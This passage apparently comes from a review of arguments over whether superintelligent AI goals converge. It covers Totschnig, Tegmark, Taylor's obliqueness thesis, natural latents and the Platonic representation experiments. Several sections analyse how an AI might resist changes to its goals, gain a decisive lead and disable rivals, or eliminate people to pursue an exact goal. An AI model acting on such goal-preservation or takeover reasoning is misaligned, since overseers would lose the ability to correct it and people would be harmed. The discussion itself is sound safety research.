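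The step from successors to designers is doubtful. An agent has a reason to share its goals with its successors because they will act on those goals. Its designers have already built it, and honouring their intentions may not advance its current goal. Everitt and colleagues' formula doesn't include earlier utility functions.

Petersen could reply that a machine still learning its goal has no complete utility function yet, so what its designers meant is relevant evidence. That would be true if the designers had built it to treat their intentions as evidence. But a machine built to choose the simplest definition that fits its samples could arrive at a coherent goal without considering anyone's intentions.

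The result also depends on whose goals count. The machine could make a trillion copies of itself that all want paperclips, and they would outnumber people by more than a hundred to one. Counting the copies as one agent would solve this, but Petersen's argument depends on there being no sharp lines between agents.

Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. For comparison, an argument with six independent steps, each 82% likely to be right, would have about the same chance of succeeding. He also allows that a goal might be simple enough that the machine didn't need to learn it, such as making as many objects as possible of an exact alloy, shape and size. If a goal like that could drive a superintelligence, he says, people would still be in serious trouble.

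### Meaning and validity

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, thinks the exception is unnecessary, because technical terms depend on theories too. The definition of the metre, for example, uses the terms "light", "vacuum" and "second". If the physics behind them turned out to be wrong, a machine that measured its clips in metres would have to reinterpret its goal. Totschnig compares this to being given instructions today that mention phlogiston or the aether. We could read them as their writers did and conclude that they can't be followed, or we could ask what the writers would have meant if they had known what we know. People who interpret old constitutions face a similar choice.

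This shows that even an exact goal can need reinterpretation, but not that the goal would change much. When an international conference redefined the metre in 1983 using the speed of light, it chose a value that kept the length the same, as nearly as anyone could measure, so a machine making 3-centimetre clips could have carried on as before.

Totschnig distinguishes a goal's meaning (what counts as a paperclip) from its validity (whether there is any good reason to make paperclips). A machine with an exact definition of a paperclip could still question the goal's validity. In Totschnig's view, a machine that understood the world in general would know that a goal gets its authority from a value it serves, and would pursue only goals it considered valid. The goal it adopted instead of making paperclips would depend on where values come from. Totschnig considers four possible sources (the objective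 world, reason, the machine's own evolution and its will) and expects the original goal to change in every case.

The first two possibilities might lead different machines to the same goal. But if a machine's values come from its own will, it could presumably choose paperclips.

Totschnig's account of validity also applies better to means than to final goals. Someone who makes paperclips to hold papers together has a reason to stop when the paper runs out. A machine that wants paperclips for their own sake has no further purpose that the clips could fail to serve. It could understand that people expect goals to serve some value, and use this to predict their behavior, without applying that expectation to its own goal. Totschnig points out that people sometimes change the direction of their lives because they change their minds about where value comes from, but people have many goals and can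 judge one by the others.

Totschnig thinks nobody can foresee what picture of the world an AI will develop, or how it will then understand its instructions, so he doesn't predict that goals will converge. He concludes that the fear of a paperclip AI and the hope of controlling a superhuman AI are both unfounded. His argument supports the second conclusion better than the first, because if nobody can predict how a machine will understand "paperclip", nobody can rule out that it will take the word to mean a piece of bent wire.

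*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis 2020) replies to Totschnig from a computer science perspective. Like Totschnig, Dennis finds it hard to imagine a superintelligent machine too rigid to revise its concept of a paperclip, but isn't convinced that this shows no such machine could exist. A utility function measures some quantity, whereas everyday goals are more abstract. A machine could therefore have a fixed procedure for counting paperclips and, separately, a rich understanding of what people mean by "paperclip". It could improve that understanding without changing the procedure, at least until it adopted a world model to which the procedure didn't apply.

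Designers could also build a machine that checks whether its goals are still worth pursuing. Dennis describes one in which "serve humanity" ranks above "make paperclips". Once it judged that the world had enough paperclips, it would start making something else. Totschnig expects much the same behaviour, but in Dennis's example the designers have supplied the higher goal.

Dennis does expect some machines to change their goals. A machine's model of the world can't be perfect, so the machine might alter its utility function by accident. A machine that uses shortcuts because it can't calculate the best action might even alter its utility function deliberately. These changes would make goals drift rather than converge.

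### Goals that physics can define

The soul-saving machine led Tegmark to ask which goals would still make sense however much a machine learned. He lists several quantities that someone could probably define exactly for any arrangement of particles:

- entropy, a measure of disorder
- the share of all matter that is in the form of one organism, such as humans or the bacterium *E. coli*
- "causal entropy", which is roughly how many future possibilities remain open
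- the machine's ability to predict the future
- the computing capacity of the universe
- the amount of consciousness in the universe, if the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi is right that consciousness corresponds to a quantity called integrated information

Tegmark doesn't recommend any of these as a goal. Without gravity, maximising entropy would eventually make the universe uniform and unchanging. Maximising consciousness could mean preferring 10 billion people in unbearable pain to 9 billion happy ones. He concludes that nobody has yet found a final goal that is both definable and desirable. People don't seem to be the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so a superintelligence with a rigorously defined goal could probably achieve it better by eliminating them.

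Tegmark's point is about which goals designers could specify. It becomes an argument for convergence only if we add that machines tend to exchange vague goals for exact ones. But a machine would judge this exchange by the goal it already had, so the fact that success at a new goal was easier to measure would not give it a reason to adopt that goal. A machine that wanted paperclips but was unsure whether a few edge cases counted would get hardly any paperclips by maximising entropy, however it settled those cases.

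Another version of the argument doesn't require exact goals to be attractive. Suppose vague goals sometimes dissolve when theories of physics change, machines then choose new goals at random, and exact goals never dissolve. More and more machines would end up with exact goals. If a tenth of the machines with vague goals switched to exact ones with each new theory, 88% of those that started with vague goals would have switched after 20 theories. But they still wouldn't share a goal, because a machine whose goal is more *E. coli* would use the same atoms differently from one whose goal is more computing capacity. A machine whose goal had dissolved might also do nothing, or crash, instead of choosing a new goal.

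The goals on the list may also be more open to reinterpretation than they look. A physicist in 1700 might have included mass, which relativity later split into two quantities. Totschnig argues that even particles, positions and moments in time cannot be identified unambiguously. "Humans" and "*E. coli*" have edge cases, as carbon does. The entropy of an arrangement of particles depends on which microscopic differences one chooses to ignore, so a machine maximising entropy would have to make that choice first.

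### Competition between goals

Goals could also converge without any machine changing its goals, if machines with certain goals kept beating the others. The LessWrong post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026) develops an argument of this kind from the work of the philosopher Nick Land. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence needn't lead to human morality, but denies that such a machine is the likely outcome of realistic training, self-modification and competition.

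Almost any goal requires an agent to preserve itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Most writers treat these as means, but Land thinks they are the only real purposes. Pollack quotes him in *Of Machines and Monkeys*: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." In other words, every final goal began as a useful means that grew until some creature wanted it for its own sake. Because intelligence improves every other means, it will become the highest goal, according to the LessWrong post.

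Pollack finds Land's claim about the origin of values plausible, but replies that if nature is all there is, people can choose whatever goals they like. The history of human goals doesn't clearly support convergence either. According to the LessWrong post, intelligence broadened people's evolved drives, so that an urge to explore the next valley eventually led to maps of the cosmic microwave background. But people with similar drives have become monks, mathematicians and chess players, so their goals broadened without converging.

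According to *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, wanting paperclips would burden a machine that had to compete with others that pursued power directly. The machine would have to keep its concept of a paperclip coherent through every major change of theory, go on wanting paperclips after learning that its goal was an accident of training, and resist changes that would make its motives more adaptable. The effort of translating between fundamental physics and paperclips is negligible in an office, but might matter in a contest for the universe.

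But a machine that valued intelligence for its own sake would have to translate its goal too, because intelligence isn't a basic quantity in physics. It would have to decide, for example, whether making a second copy of itself counted as an increase in intelligence. Any competitor needs to keep track of its own abilities, so this machine might do some of the translation as part of work it needed to do anyway. If wanting paperclips takes even slightly more work than wanting intelligence, strong orthogonality is false, but the difference could still be too small to decide any competition.

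### When a small cost matters

The effect of using resources on translation depends on how often the machine does it. In a hypothetical race, two machines start with equal resources. One wants power and grows by 10% in each period. The other wants paperclips and grows by 9.9%, because it uses some resources on translation every period. After 1,000 periods, the first machine is (1.1/1.099)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.5, times as large as the second. After 5,000 periods, it is about 94 times as large, and the paperclip machine has about 1% of their combined resources. But if the paperclip machine uses 1% of its resources on translation once and then also grows by 10%, it stays 1% behind.

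Changes of theory fall between these cases. If the machine loses 1% of its resources with each change, ten changes leave it about 10% behind. The gap grows only while theories keep changing, so a machine that had reached a final theory of physics would fall no further behind. The race might also end because there are no more galaxies to claim, since the expansion of the universe limits how many anyone can reach.

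The paperclip machine could avoid much of the burden by putting off the translation of its goal. People could make paperclips for Yudkowsky's aliens without wanting any themselves, and the machine could likewise pursue science and power as means. It could decide exactly what a paperclip is after it had finished competing, and until then it would only have to preserve its records of the goal.

*Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a more general version of this reply, Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption". Someone who wants to create as much happiness as possible can compete with a paperclip maximizer by doing everything the maximizer does until the end, then using the resources for happiness instead of paperclips. If this works, neither goal is a handicap. A paperclip maximizer could likewise copy a machine whose goal was power.

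The LessWrong post anticipates part of this reply. It accepts that a machine can seek intelligence without valuing it for its own sake, but argues that a machine's motives must also survive reflection, changes of ontology and unexpected events. A machine could lose track of its goal while putting off the translation, but that would be drift, which might leave it with almost any goal.

Copying doesn't always work. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip machine couldn't copy them without destroying the material it wanted for paperclips. A machine that wanted intelligence would have a similar problem if it needed some of that material for its computers. Competition might therefore favour fast expansion over intelligence. Carlsmith also points out that agents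 that don't mind if their values drift don't have to use resources to prevent it. If that advantage decided the competition, the winners' goals would keep changing and might never converge.

A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that huge numbers of simple, quickly mutating agents might outcompete very intelligent ones, and gives the success of ants as an example. Another user replies that ants aren't competing with people for control of the universe, and that if they were, people could change their environment too much for the ants to adapt.

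### An early winner

A machine with a narrow goal might need to compete only until it gained a decisive lead. It could then disable its rivals and make paperclips without competition. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this possibility "the real crux" and argues that the winner would still need great intelligence to keep control, because it would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants.

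This is a good reason for the winner to stay intelligent, but it could stay intelligent in order to make paperclips. It might grow more slowly than a machine that wanted power, but no such machine would be left to overtake it. Competition could return if copying errors gave some of its descendants different goals. The winner could make this much less likely by comparing copies and correcting errors, as computers already do with stored data.

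The LessWrong post also argues that a machine reflective enough to defeat everyone else would have to notice that its goal was an accident of training. But the machine could notice this and keep the goal anyway. The post accepts that a machine could understand human morality perfectly without adopting it, and understanding where its own goal came from might not change that goal either.

The post says its view would be weaker if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through major changes of ontology, or if agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence in complex environments. It also concedes that its view would be much less comforting if an early winner locked in a narrow goal, even one that selection would have worked against in the long run.

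## Shared concepts in trained networks and what they imply for goals

How much extra work a machine must do to keep pursuing paperclips depends partly on whether it would need the concept of a paperclip anyway. A machine that pursues diamonds may have less to do, because any learner that predicts how materials behave has a use for a category of very hard carbon crystals, whatever its goal is. A diamond maximizer that adopted a new physics could therefore expect to find this category in its new model and attach its old goal to it.

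A natural abstraction is a category that many different learners would arrive at in the same environment. The idea resembles Lewis's view that some things are more natural referents for words than others, but it is a claim about what learners do, so experiments can test it.

### Comparing neighbours

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different training data and purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's comparison of what people perceive to shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, pictures and captions are two kinds of shadow cast by the same world.

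A network represents each input as a list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in space. Huh and colleagues compared networks by looking at which points lie close together. Suppose you give 1,024 pictures to a vision network and their captions to a language network. For each picture, you find the ten nearest pictures and the ten captions nearest to its own caption. The picture's score is the fraction of those ten captions that belong to those ten pictures, so three matches give 0.3. The score for the two networks is the average over all the pictures. It would be about 0.01 if the networks arranged their points independently, and 1 if they agreed on every neighbour.

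Among 78 vision networks, those that solved more benchmark tasks tended to have more similar representations. Better language networks also had representations more similar to those of vision networks, but the similarity score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to fit their data in simple ways. The first reason applies only to learners that must do many things well, and they accept that a system built for one narrow task might use shortcuts that no other system shares. A diamond maximizer has only one goal, but it would still need broad knowledge, because making a great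 many diamonds takes mining, chemistry and an understanding of anyone who might interfere.

### How far the agreement goes

Some of the apparent convergence came from how it was measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that some measures give wide networks a high score even when the networks have nothing in common. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers also raises the scores of networks with many layers. To correct for both problems, they paired the captions with pictures at random and worked out what scores chance alone would produce.

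Gröger and colleagues then measured how strongly a language network's similarity to vision networks correlated with its ability. After the correction, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares the whole arrangement of points, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart those things are. Shared neighbours might be enough for a goal about a category. An agent that wants diamonds needs its new model to group diamonds together, but the distance from that group to the rubies doesn't matter.

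Two later papers dispute the details. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, joined all the points in each network into a tree with the smallest total length. More capable networks shared more of these links, which suggests agreement beyond small neighbourhoods, but the trend flattened when shared links also had to have similar lengths. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared links join a point to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the earlier evidence. They also argue that correcting the best match over all layers can hide a real trend. When they chose the layers in advance, the trend kept its direction. They regard convergence of the whole arrangement as an open question.

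A more serious problem for goals is that the shared categories may be very broad. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with far more pictures and captions. A vision network and a language network scored 0.135 with 1,024 picture-caption pairs and 0.008 with 15 million. Two networks of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. In a small collection, both networks may match a picture of a car with the same other car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision network finds a car in the same pose, while the language network finds a caption about the same model of car.

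The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection. Vision and language networks therefore seem to form similar broad groups but arrange the members differently. Stronger networks may not reduce this difference, since recent language networks with better scores on reasoning tests didn't continue the trend Huh and colleagues had found. If an agent's old and new models differed as much as these two kinds of network, a goal about diamonds in general would be easier to carry over than one about diamonds of a particular cut.

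### Prediction and unfamiliar matter

An agent's world model has to predict what will happen, not just sort pictures and captions. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the results of actions in five simulated environments, including a maze and a rope. Each predictor's input came from a different vision network. Predictors with transformer vision networks generally grew more alike during training, although their inputs described the same scene differently. One with a ResNet, an older design, stayed different. Learning to predict the same world seems to make networks more alike, but it didn't overcome every difference in design.

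Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 networks that process molecules, materials or proteins. Some take chemical structures written as text as input and others take the positions of atoms in space, but they represented small molecules in similar ways. Networks that predicted a material's energy more accurately also had representations more similar to those of the best network. On structures very unlike their training data, however, nearly all of the networks produced similar representations that contained little information.

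This last result is a reason for caution about ontology changes, because an agent is most likely to replace its model of physics when it meets things the model can't explain. Two networks may represent such things similarly only because both miss most of the differences between those things. High similarity between the networks would then be a bad sign for a goal that depended on one of the missing differences.

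Networks may also agree because they were trained on similar data. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three of four language networks reliably grouped concepts from related topics, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms that looked different on the page. This suggests that most of them had learned which words tend to occur together in similar training text rather than a deeper common meaning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the alignment is accidental correlation. An agent with a new physics would have evidence that no current network has seen, so comparing networks trained on much the same internet text only indirectly tests whether the agent's concepts would last.

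### Looking for individual concepts

Neighbour scores don't identify particular concepts. To look for those, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the activity of the network being studied into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes features in several language networks, including one that responds to cardinal numbers and another that responds to nationalities. When two of these networks read the same text, they shared about 24 of their 32 most active features.

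Separate searches for features in the same network can produce different lists. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) repeated the search on the same network with the same data, changing only the random starting values. In one case, only 30% of the features matched. If the network had a single true list of features, the searches should have found the same one. A feature called "diamond" in one list might therefore have no exact counterpart in another, even though the network is the same.

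Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, instead trained one dictionary for four language networks from different families. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the networks' activity as separate dictionaries did. This shows that a common vocabulary is possible, but the networks might not have developed it independently, because the training rewarded features that worked for all four.

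An agent that wants to keep its goal may only need to be able to translate its old concepts into its new model. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents a method that translates between different text networks' representations without any examples of matching pairs. It worked well enough to extract information about diseases from the representations of patients' records. An agent with a similar method might find "diamond" in its new model without a teacher, though translating between two theories of physics could be much harder than between two networks that learned from human text.

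### Natural latents

Experiments can test only existing networks, but Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about agents that make the same predictions applies regardless of how the agents learned to make them. The theorem concerns latent variables, the hidden variables an agent uses to explain what it observes.

For example, suppose Alice sees 1,000 flips of a coin, divides them into two halves of 500, and explains them by the coin's bias, its unknown probability of landing heads. A variable is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy, and the bias satisfies both. Mediation means that the halves are independent given the bias, so once Alice knows the bias, seeing one half doesn't help her predict the other. Redundancy means that either half is enough to recover the bias, though only approximately. For a coin that is close to fair, an estimate from 500 flips has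 a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 0.022.

Bob makes the same predictions without using the concept of bias. He explains the flips by the coin's shape and the way a machine throws it. If his variables also make the two halves independent, then by Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, the bias in Alice's model is a function of his variables, at least approximately. Both halves contain information about the bias, and in Bob's model the halves can share information only through his variables, so his variables must contain that information too.

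Nothing weaker than these two conditions would guarantee a translation. Bob could use the first 500 flips as his latent variable, because once he knows them, they are fixed and can't vary with the second half. Alice's variable must be a function of Bob's even in this case, so it has to be recoverable from the first half alone. By the same reasoning, it has to be recoverable from the second half alone. "The bias and the result of the 17th flip" fails because the result of the 17th flip can't be recovered from the second half.

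Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples. Any reasonably large part of a gas in equilibrium has nearly the same temperature, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about one part from the details of a distant part. This may help explain why temperature survived the move to quantum physics, the change that worried de Blanc. Diamond seems similar. If you cut a crystal in two, you can learn the hardness and atomic spacing of one piece by examining the other, but you learn little about its scratches.

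The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but the agent still has to find it. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about communication, where agents must work out which words refer to which natural latents. The theorem also doesn't provide a cut-off for the variable being translated. The coin's bias carries over to Bob's model, but an agent that wants to make unfair coins still has to decide whether 0.51 counts as unfair. Likewise, the proportion of carbon-14 may be the same in both pieces of a diamond, which would make it easy to find in a new model, but the agent would still have to decide how much carbon-14 a diamond can contain and still count as a diamond.

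*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a weakness of natural latents when two agents' predictions match only approximately. For example, Alice believes that two messages of a million random bits are unrelated. Bob agrees, except that he sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that the second is a copy of the first. Alice needs no latent variable, while Bob needs one that records whether there was a copy and, if so, the whole message. Each choice meets both conditions for a natural latent almost exactly in that agent's own model, yet Bob's variable contains on average about 1,000 bits that Alice's lacks. An agent that changes theories could easily be in this position, since a new theory's predictions usually differ slightly from the old one's even where the old one worked well.

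It is also unclear how many everyday concepts are natural latents. A comment in *natural latents the math* calls it an open question which environments and agents produce many of them. Condensation, a theory with a similar approach, assumes that agents agree on a few observations, such as the readings of scientific instruments. According to *condensation and relevance*, it aims to show that under further assumptions they will also share abstract concepts.

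### Shared concepts and different goals

Suppose "diamond" is a natural abstraction, and three machines each have a variable d in their models for the amount of diamond in the world. The first machine's utility is d, the second's is −d, and the third's doesn't depend on d. As they learn more physics, all three get better at predicting d, but this gives them no reason to agree about whether diamonds are worth making.

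Convergence of concepts is therefore different from convergence of goals, and may make it less likely. A shared category lets an agent keep an arbitrary goal after its ontology changes, so the machine that wants diamonds and the machine that wants to destroy them can both keep their goals. Shared concepts also weaken the argument that competition will eliminate such machines, because an agent that needs the concept of diamond for its predictions has already done much of the work of translating its goal. Even if all capable learners formed a concept of harm, some might not care about avoiding it.

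The steps of this argument have different kinds of support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Separately trained networks form similar broad categories | Experiments, with disagreement about how far the similarity goes |
| A natural latent has a counterpart in other models that make the same predictions and explain what the parts have in common | Proof |
| "Diamond" is approximately a natural latent | Informal argument |
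| An agent that changes its physics will find the counterpart and attach its goal to it | Conjecture |
| Contrived goals are harder to keep than natural ones | Conjecture, with indirect support from the idea that networks favour simple fits |

None of the experiments above tests whether an agent keeps its goal when its world model changes. Researchers could test this directly by training an agent to pursue one kind of object, leading it to replace its world model, and seeing what it pursues afterwards.

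### Diamonds until 2050, rubies afterwards

Some goals, such as making diamonds until 2050 and rubies afterwards, don't match any category that a learner would need for its predictions. But the parts of this goal are natural categories, so an agent that can find diamonds, rubies and dates in its new model needs only a short rule to combine them.

The extra difficulty comes from having more concepts to translate. Suppose each concept has a 95% chance of surviving any one change of theory, independently of the others. After ten changes, the goal of making diamonds has about a 60% chance of surviving, while the goal that needs all three concepts has about a 21% chance. Clocks moving at different speeds also disagree in relativity, so an agent with factories on fast spaceships would have to choose whose clock determines when 2050 begins. A goal with no natural parts would be even harder to translate.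 An agent that wanted to protect an arbitrary list of a billion crystals would have to find every one of them again in its new model.

A network might also learn a natural goal when its engineers intended a contrived one. If they train it before 2050 and reward it only for diamonds, the rewards fit "diamonds" and "diamonds until 2050, rubies afterwards" equally well. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis that networks favour simple fits suggests that it would learn the first, but the hypothesis is about representations and may not extend to goals. The engineers could remove the ambiguity by rewarding the network for rubies in simulations set after 2050.

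An agent that already has the contrived goal has the usual reason to resist rounding, since a successor that wanted only diamonds would make no rubies after 2050. Rounding therefore seems more likely during training that the agent doesn't control, or when the agent simplifies its concepts without noticing that its goal depends on the details.

If contrived goals are harder to keep, strong orthogonality is false for them. But the added difficulty depends on how complicated a goal is, not on whether it is good for people. A goal about diamonds would be among the easiest to keep. A goal about human welfare could be much harder, because it involves concepts such as person, pain and consent, although those concepts might also be natural for a machine that had learned mostly from human writing.

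## The obliqueness thesis: goals that change without converging

If some goals are easier to keep than others, intelligence and goals aren't fully independent, even if intelligent agents never end up with the same goals. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk, defended a view of this kind in 2024 and called it the obliqueness thesis. Taylor rejects strong orthogonality, which treats intelligence and values as independent, like perpendicular axes on a graph. Taylor also rejects the opposite view, that final goals converge as intelligence grows, which Taylor calls diagonality and associates with Nick Land. In Taylor's view, a mind doesn't divide neatly into values that learning doesn't change and beliefs on which all learners eventually agree. Some parts of it change as the agent gets smarter but don't end up the same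 in every agent.

Taylor reads strong orthogonality as a claim about program length: the code for an intelligent agent with a given goal should be about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal. If a planner takes a million lines and a description of diamond, written from scratch, takes a thousand, the agent should take about 1,001,000. But a planner that understands chemistry already contains a description of diamond, so ten extra lines that point to it may be enough. This counts against the strong form as Taylor reads it, because the extra code a goal needs depends on what the agent already knows.

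### Ideal agents and real ones

Arguments for orthogonality often begin with an ideal agent that assigns a probability to every hypothesis, updates the probabilities correctly and takes the action with the highest expected utility. These rules don't restrict what the utilities are, so an agent can follow them equally well whether its goal is to make paperclips or staples. Taylor agrees that this is evidence against convergence. But no real agent can follow the rules in a complicated environment, because the calculations would take too long. An argument about ideal agents therefore assumes extreme intelligence, whereas the orthogonality thesis is supposed to cover every level of intelligence.

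Less intelligent agents have messier preferences. Someone might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. A trader could charge this person a penny for each swap, and after three swaps the person would have their original drink back and be three pennies poorer. Taylor expects very intelligent agents to get rid of preferences that others can exploit like this. Circular preferences would then be hard to combine with high intelligence, and perfectly consistent ones hard to combine with low intelligence, which contradicts strong orthogonality. Taylor thinks this also casts some doubt on the weak form, since inconsistent preferences limit how intelligent an agent can be.

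The argument restricts the form of an agent's preferences but hardly restricts their content. The tea drinker can become consistent by giving up any one of the three preferences. Giving up the preference for tea over coffee makes coffee the favourite, while giving up one of the others makes it juice or tea. So becoming more rational changes what this person wants but doesn't determine what they will want. This is the pattern Taylor describes, and it doesn't make the paperclip machine any less possible.

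Few dispute that goals depend on intelligence to some degree. Taylor pointed out in a reply to a commenter that animals that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis already makes an exception for goals that are too complex for the agent.

### Exchanging beliefs for values

Taylor also argues that we can't tell from an agent's behaviour how much of it comes from beliefs and how much from values. Suppose a prospecting machine can dig on the north or the south side of a hill, and considers two worlds equally likely. In world A, digging north yields six diamonds and digging south none. In world B, digging south yields four and digging north none. If each diamond is worth 1, digging north has an expected utility of 3 and digging south has 2, so the machine digs north.

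Now raise the probability of world A to 2/3 and halve the utility of everything that happens there. Digging north is worth 2/3 × 3, or 2, and digging south is worth 1/3 × 4, or 4/3. The machine still digs north. For an action with utility a in world A and b in world B,

(2/3)·(a/2) + (1/3)·b = (2/3)·(a/2 + b/2).

Every action scores two-thirds of what it scored before, so their ranking stays the same. An observer couldn't tell whether the machine considers the worlds equally likely, or considers A twice as likely as B but cares half as much about diamonds in A. Watching the machine learn wouldn't help, because new evidence changes the odds by the same factor in both descriptions.

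The exchange works only if each outcome specifies the world as well as the number of diamonds, because four diamonds must now be worth 2 in world A and 4 in world B. If the machine's utility depends only on the number of diamonds, the second description doesn't apply.

Taylor argues that if beliefs and values are interchangeable, values probably aren't independent of intelligence, since hardly anyone thinks beliefs are. Taylor considers this weaker than the argument from bounded reasoning and anticipates the reply that one component of belief, such as the probabilities an agent starts with, might also be independent of intelligence. The reply works for the prospecting machine, because both descriptions of it have starting probabilities and utilities that evidence never alters. Interchanging beliefs and values makes it unclear what the machine values, but doesn't make those values change.

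Yudkowsky's story about aliens who pay for paperclips also works by replacing a strange desire with a strange belief. Taylor basically accepts the story but draws a different lesson. People who became more intelligent would revise their opinions about which aliens were honest and what the aliens would count as a paperclip. If wanting paperclips for their own sake is like having those beliefs, it should be open to revision too.

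### Bets on mathematics

Taylor doubts that realistic agents have a fixed component of this kind. The main evidence comes from logical induction, an algorithm that Taylor and four colleagues published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, but a real agent may not know whether a very distant digit of pi is even, and needs a sensible way to guess.

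The algorithm runs a betting market. Each statement has a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the ticket's price is the statement's current probability. The traders are computer programs, and more of them join at every step. A theorem prover derives consequences from the axioms and settles bets. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If tickets for "this digit is even" sold at 10 cents for one distant digit after another, a trader could keep making money by buying them all, so the price has to move towards 50 cents. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but Taylor considers it among the best available models of how a limited reasoner improves.

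The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecidable, meaning the axioms neither prove nor refute them. The theorem prover never settles bets on these statements, so two versions of the algorithm can disagree about them forever. This is evidence against diagonality. But the prices of these bets also change before reaching their final levels, as traders discover links with other statements, and it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable. The algorithm therefore doesn't divide into beliefs that converge and value-like opinions that stay fixed.

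Taylor suggests adding symbols for utility to the language in which the traders bet. A diamond maximizer built this way might have a ticket for "a carbon-14 diamond is worth as much as an ordinary one", which its axioms don't decide. The price might start at 0.5 and rise to 0.8 as traders find more properties that the two kinds share. In a second machine, where the traders start with different budgets, the price might settle at 0.3. Both machines have learned the same physics and changed what they value, but their values haven't converged.

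One commenter thought undecidable statements were no problem for strong orthogonality, because the thesis already allows for the difficulty of working out how to achieve a goal. If the best way to make diamonds depends on an undecidable statement, that is part of the difficulty of making diamonds. This answers questions about means well, but the carbon-14 ticket concerns what counts as success. A better defence is that designers could write the utility function in ordinary code, like Dennis's fixed procedure for counting paperclips, and use the market only to predict what the code will return, rather than to set values. This would work until the machine adopted a world model to which the code didn't apply.

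### Values that belong to an old model

Taylor argues from ontological change that an agent's intelligence is correlated with its utility function, because people usually state a utility function in terms of some ontology, and more intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies. Human evolution, for example, produced desires for food, social acceptance and other things that helped people reproduce. It had no access to modern physics, so human values are unlikely to be stated in terms of physics. Taylor says paperclips seem most relevant to minds at about the human level and become a less natural category for more intelligent minds.

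The argument shows that the terms an agent uses to describe its goal change with intelligence, but not that what it wants changes. A physicist and a plumber describe hot water differently but can both want a hot bath. Taylor therefore also needs the claim that translating goals into new terms usually distorts them, which rests on the view that no measure of distortion is privileged. The evidence for this claim is mixed. The concept of temperature survived a change of physics, but "mass" split into two concepts. In de Blanc's corridor, the goal of standing at the end survived, but the goal of standing in the third cell didn't.

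Taylor promises to abandon the argument if someone finds a satisfactory method of translation. Wei Dai replied that the failures so far are very weak evidence that none exists, and that a generic algorithm might one day translate values between any two ontologies. That is fair, because few people have worked on the problem. But where two translations fit the old goal equally well, as with "mass", agents with different algorithms could still end up with different goals.

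### Three degrees or sixty

The thesis doesn't specify how far values are from being independent of intelligence. Taylor's rough guess is that the two are 3 degrees apart, where 0 would be full convergence and 90 full independence. A commenter guessed 60. Taylor admits that it is unclear what the number measures. One possible interpretation treats the cosine of the angle as a correlation, which makes 3 degrees a correlation of 0.999 and 60 degrees a correlation of 0.5. On that reading, Taylor's guess is very close to the diagonal view that Taylor rejects, and none of the four arguments supports so small an angle. Circular preferences, exchanged probabilities, undecidable statements and warped translations all give reasons for goals to change, but not a common direction for the change.

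The same commenter thought weak orthogonality survives, because an arbitrarily intelligent agent should in principle be able to have any coherent goal stated in an ontology that closely matches reality. Taylor had also warned that a powerful search inside an agent might produce a subprocess with its own goals, which then takes over. The commenter was confident that an agent could defend itself against this.

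Dai asked whether obliqueness makes any practical difference, since if superintelligences don't all end up with the same values, it matters as much as ever which values they have. Taylor disagreed, arguing that people have less influence over the result than they hoped, and that they can pass on only a translation of their values, which differs from the original. Taylor thinks it is impossible to align a superintelligence with people's current values, and recommends focusing on preferences about modest increases in intelligence. Dai would rather keep options open than bet on one side of an unsettled philosophical question.

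### Minds that do science

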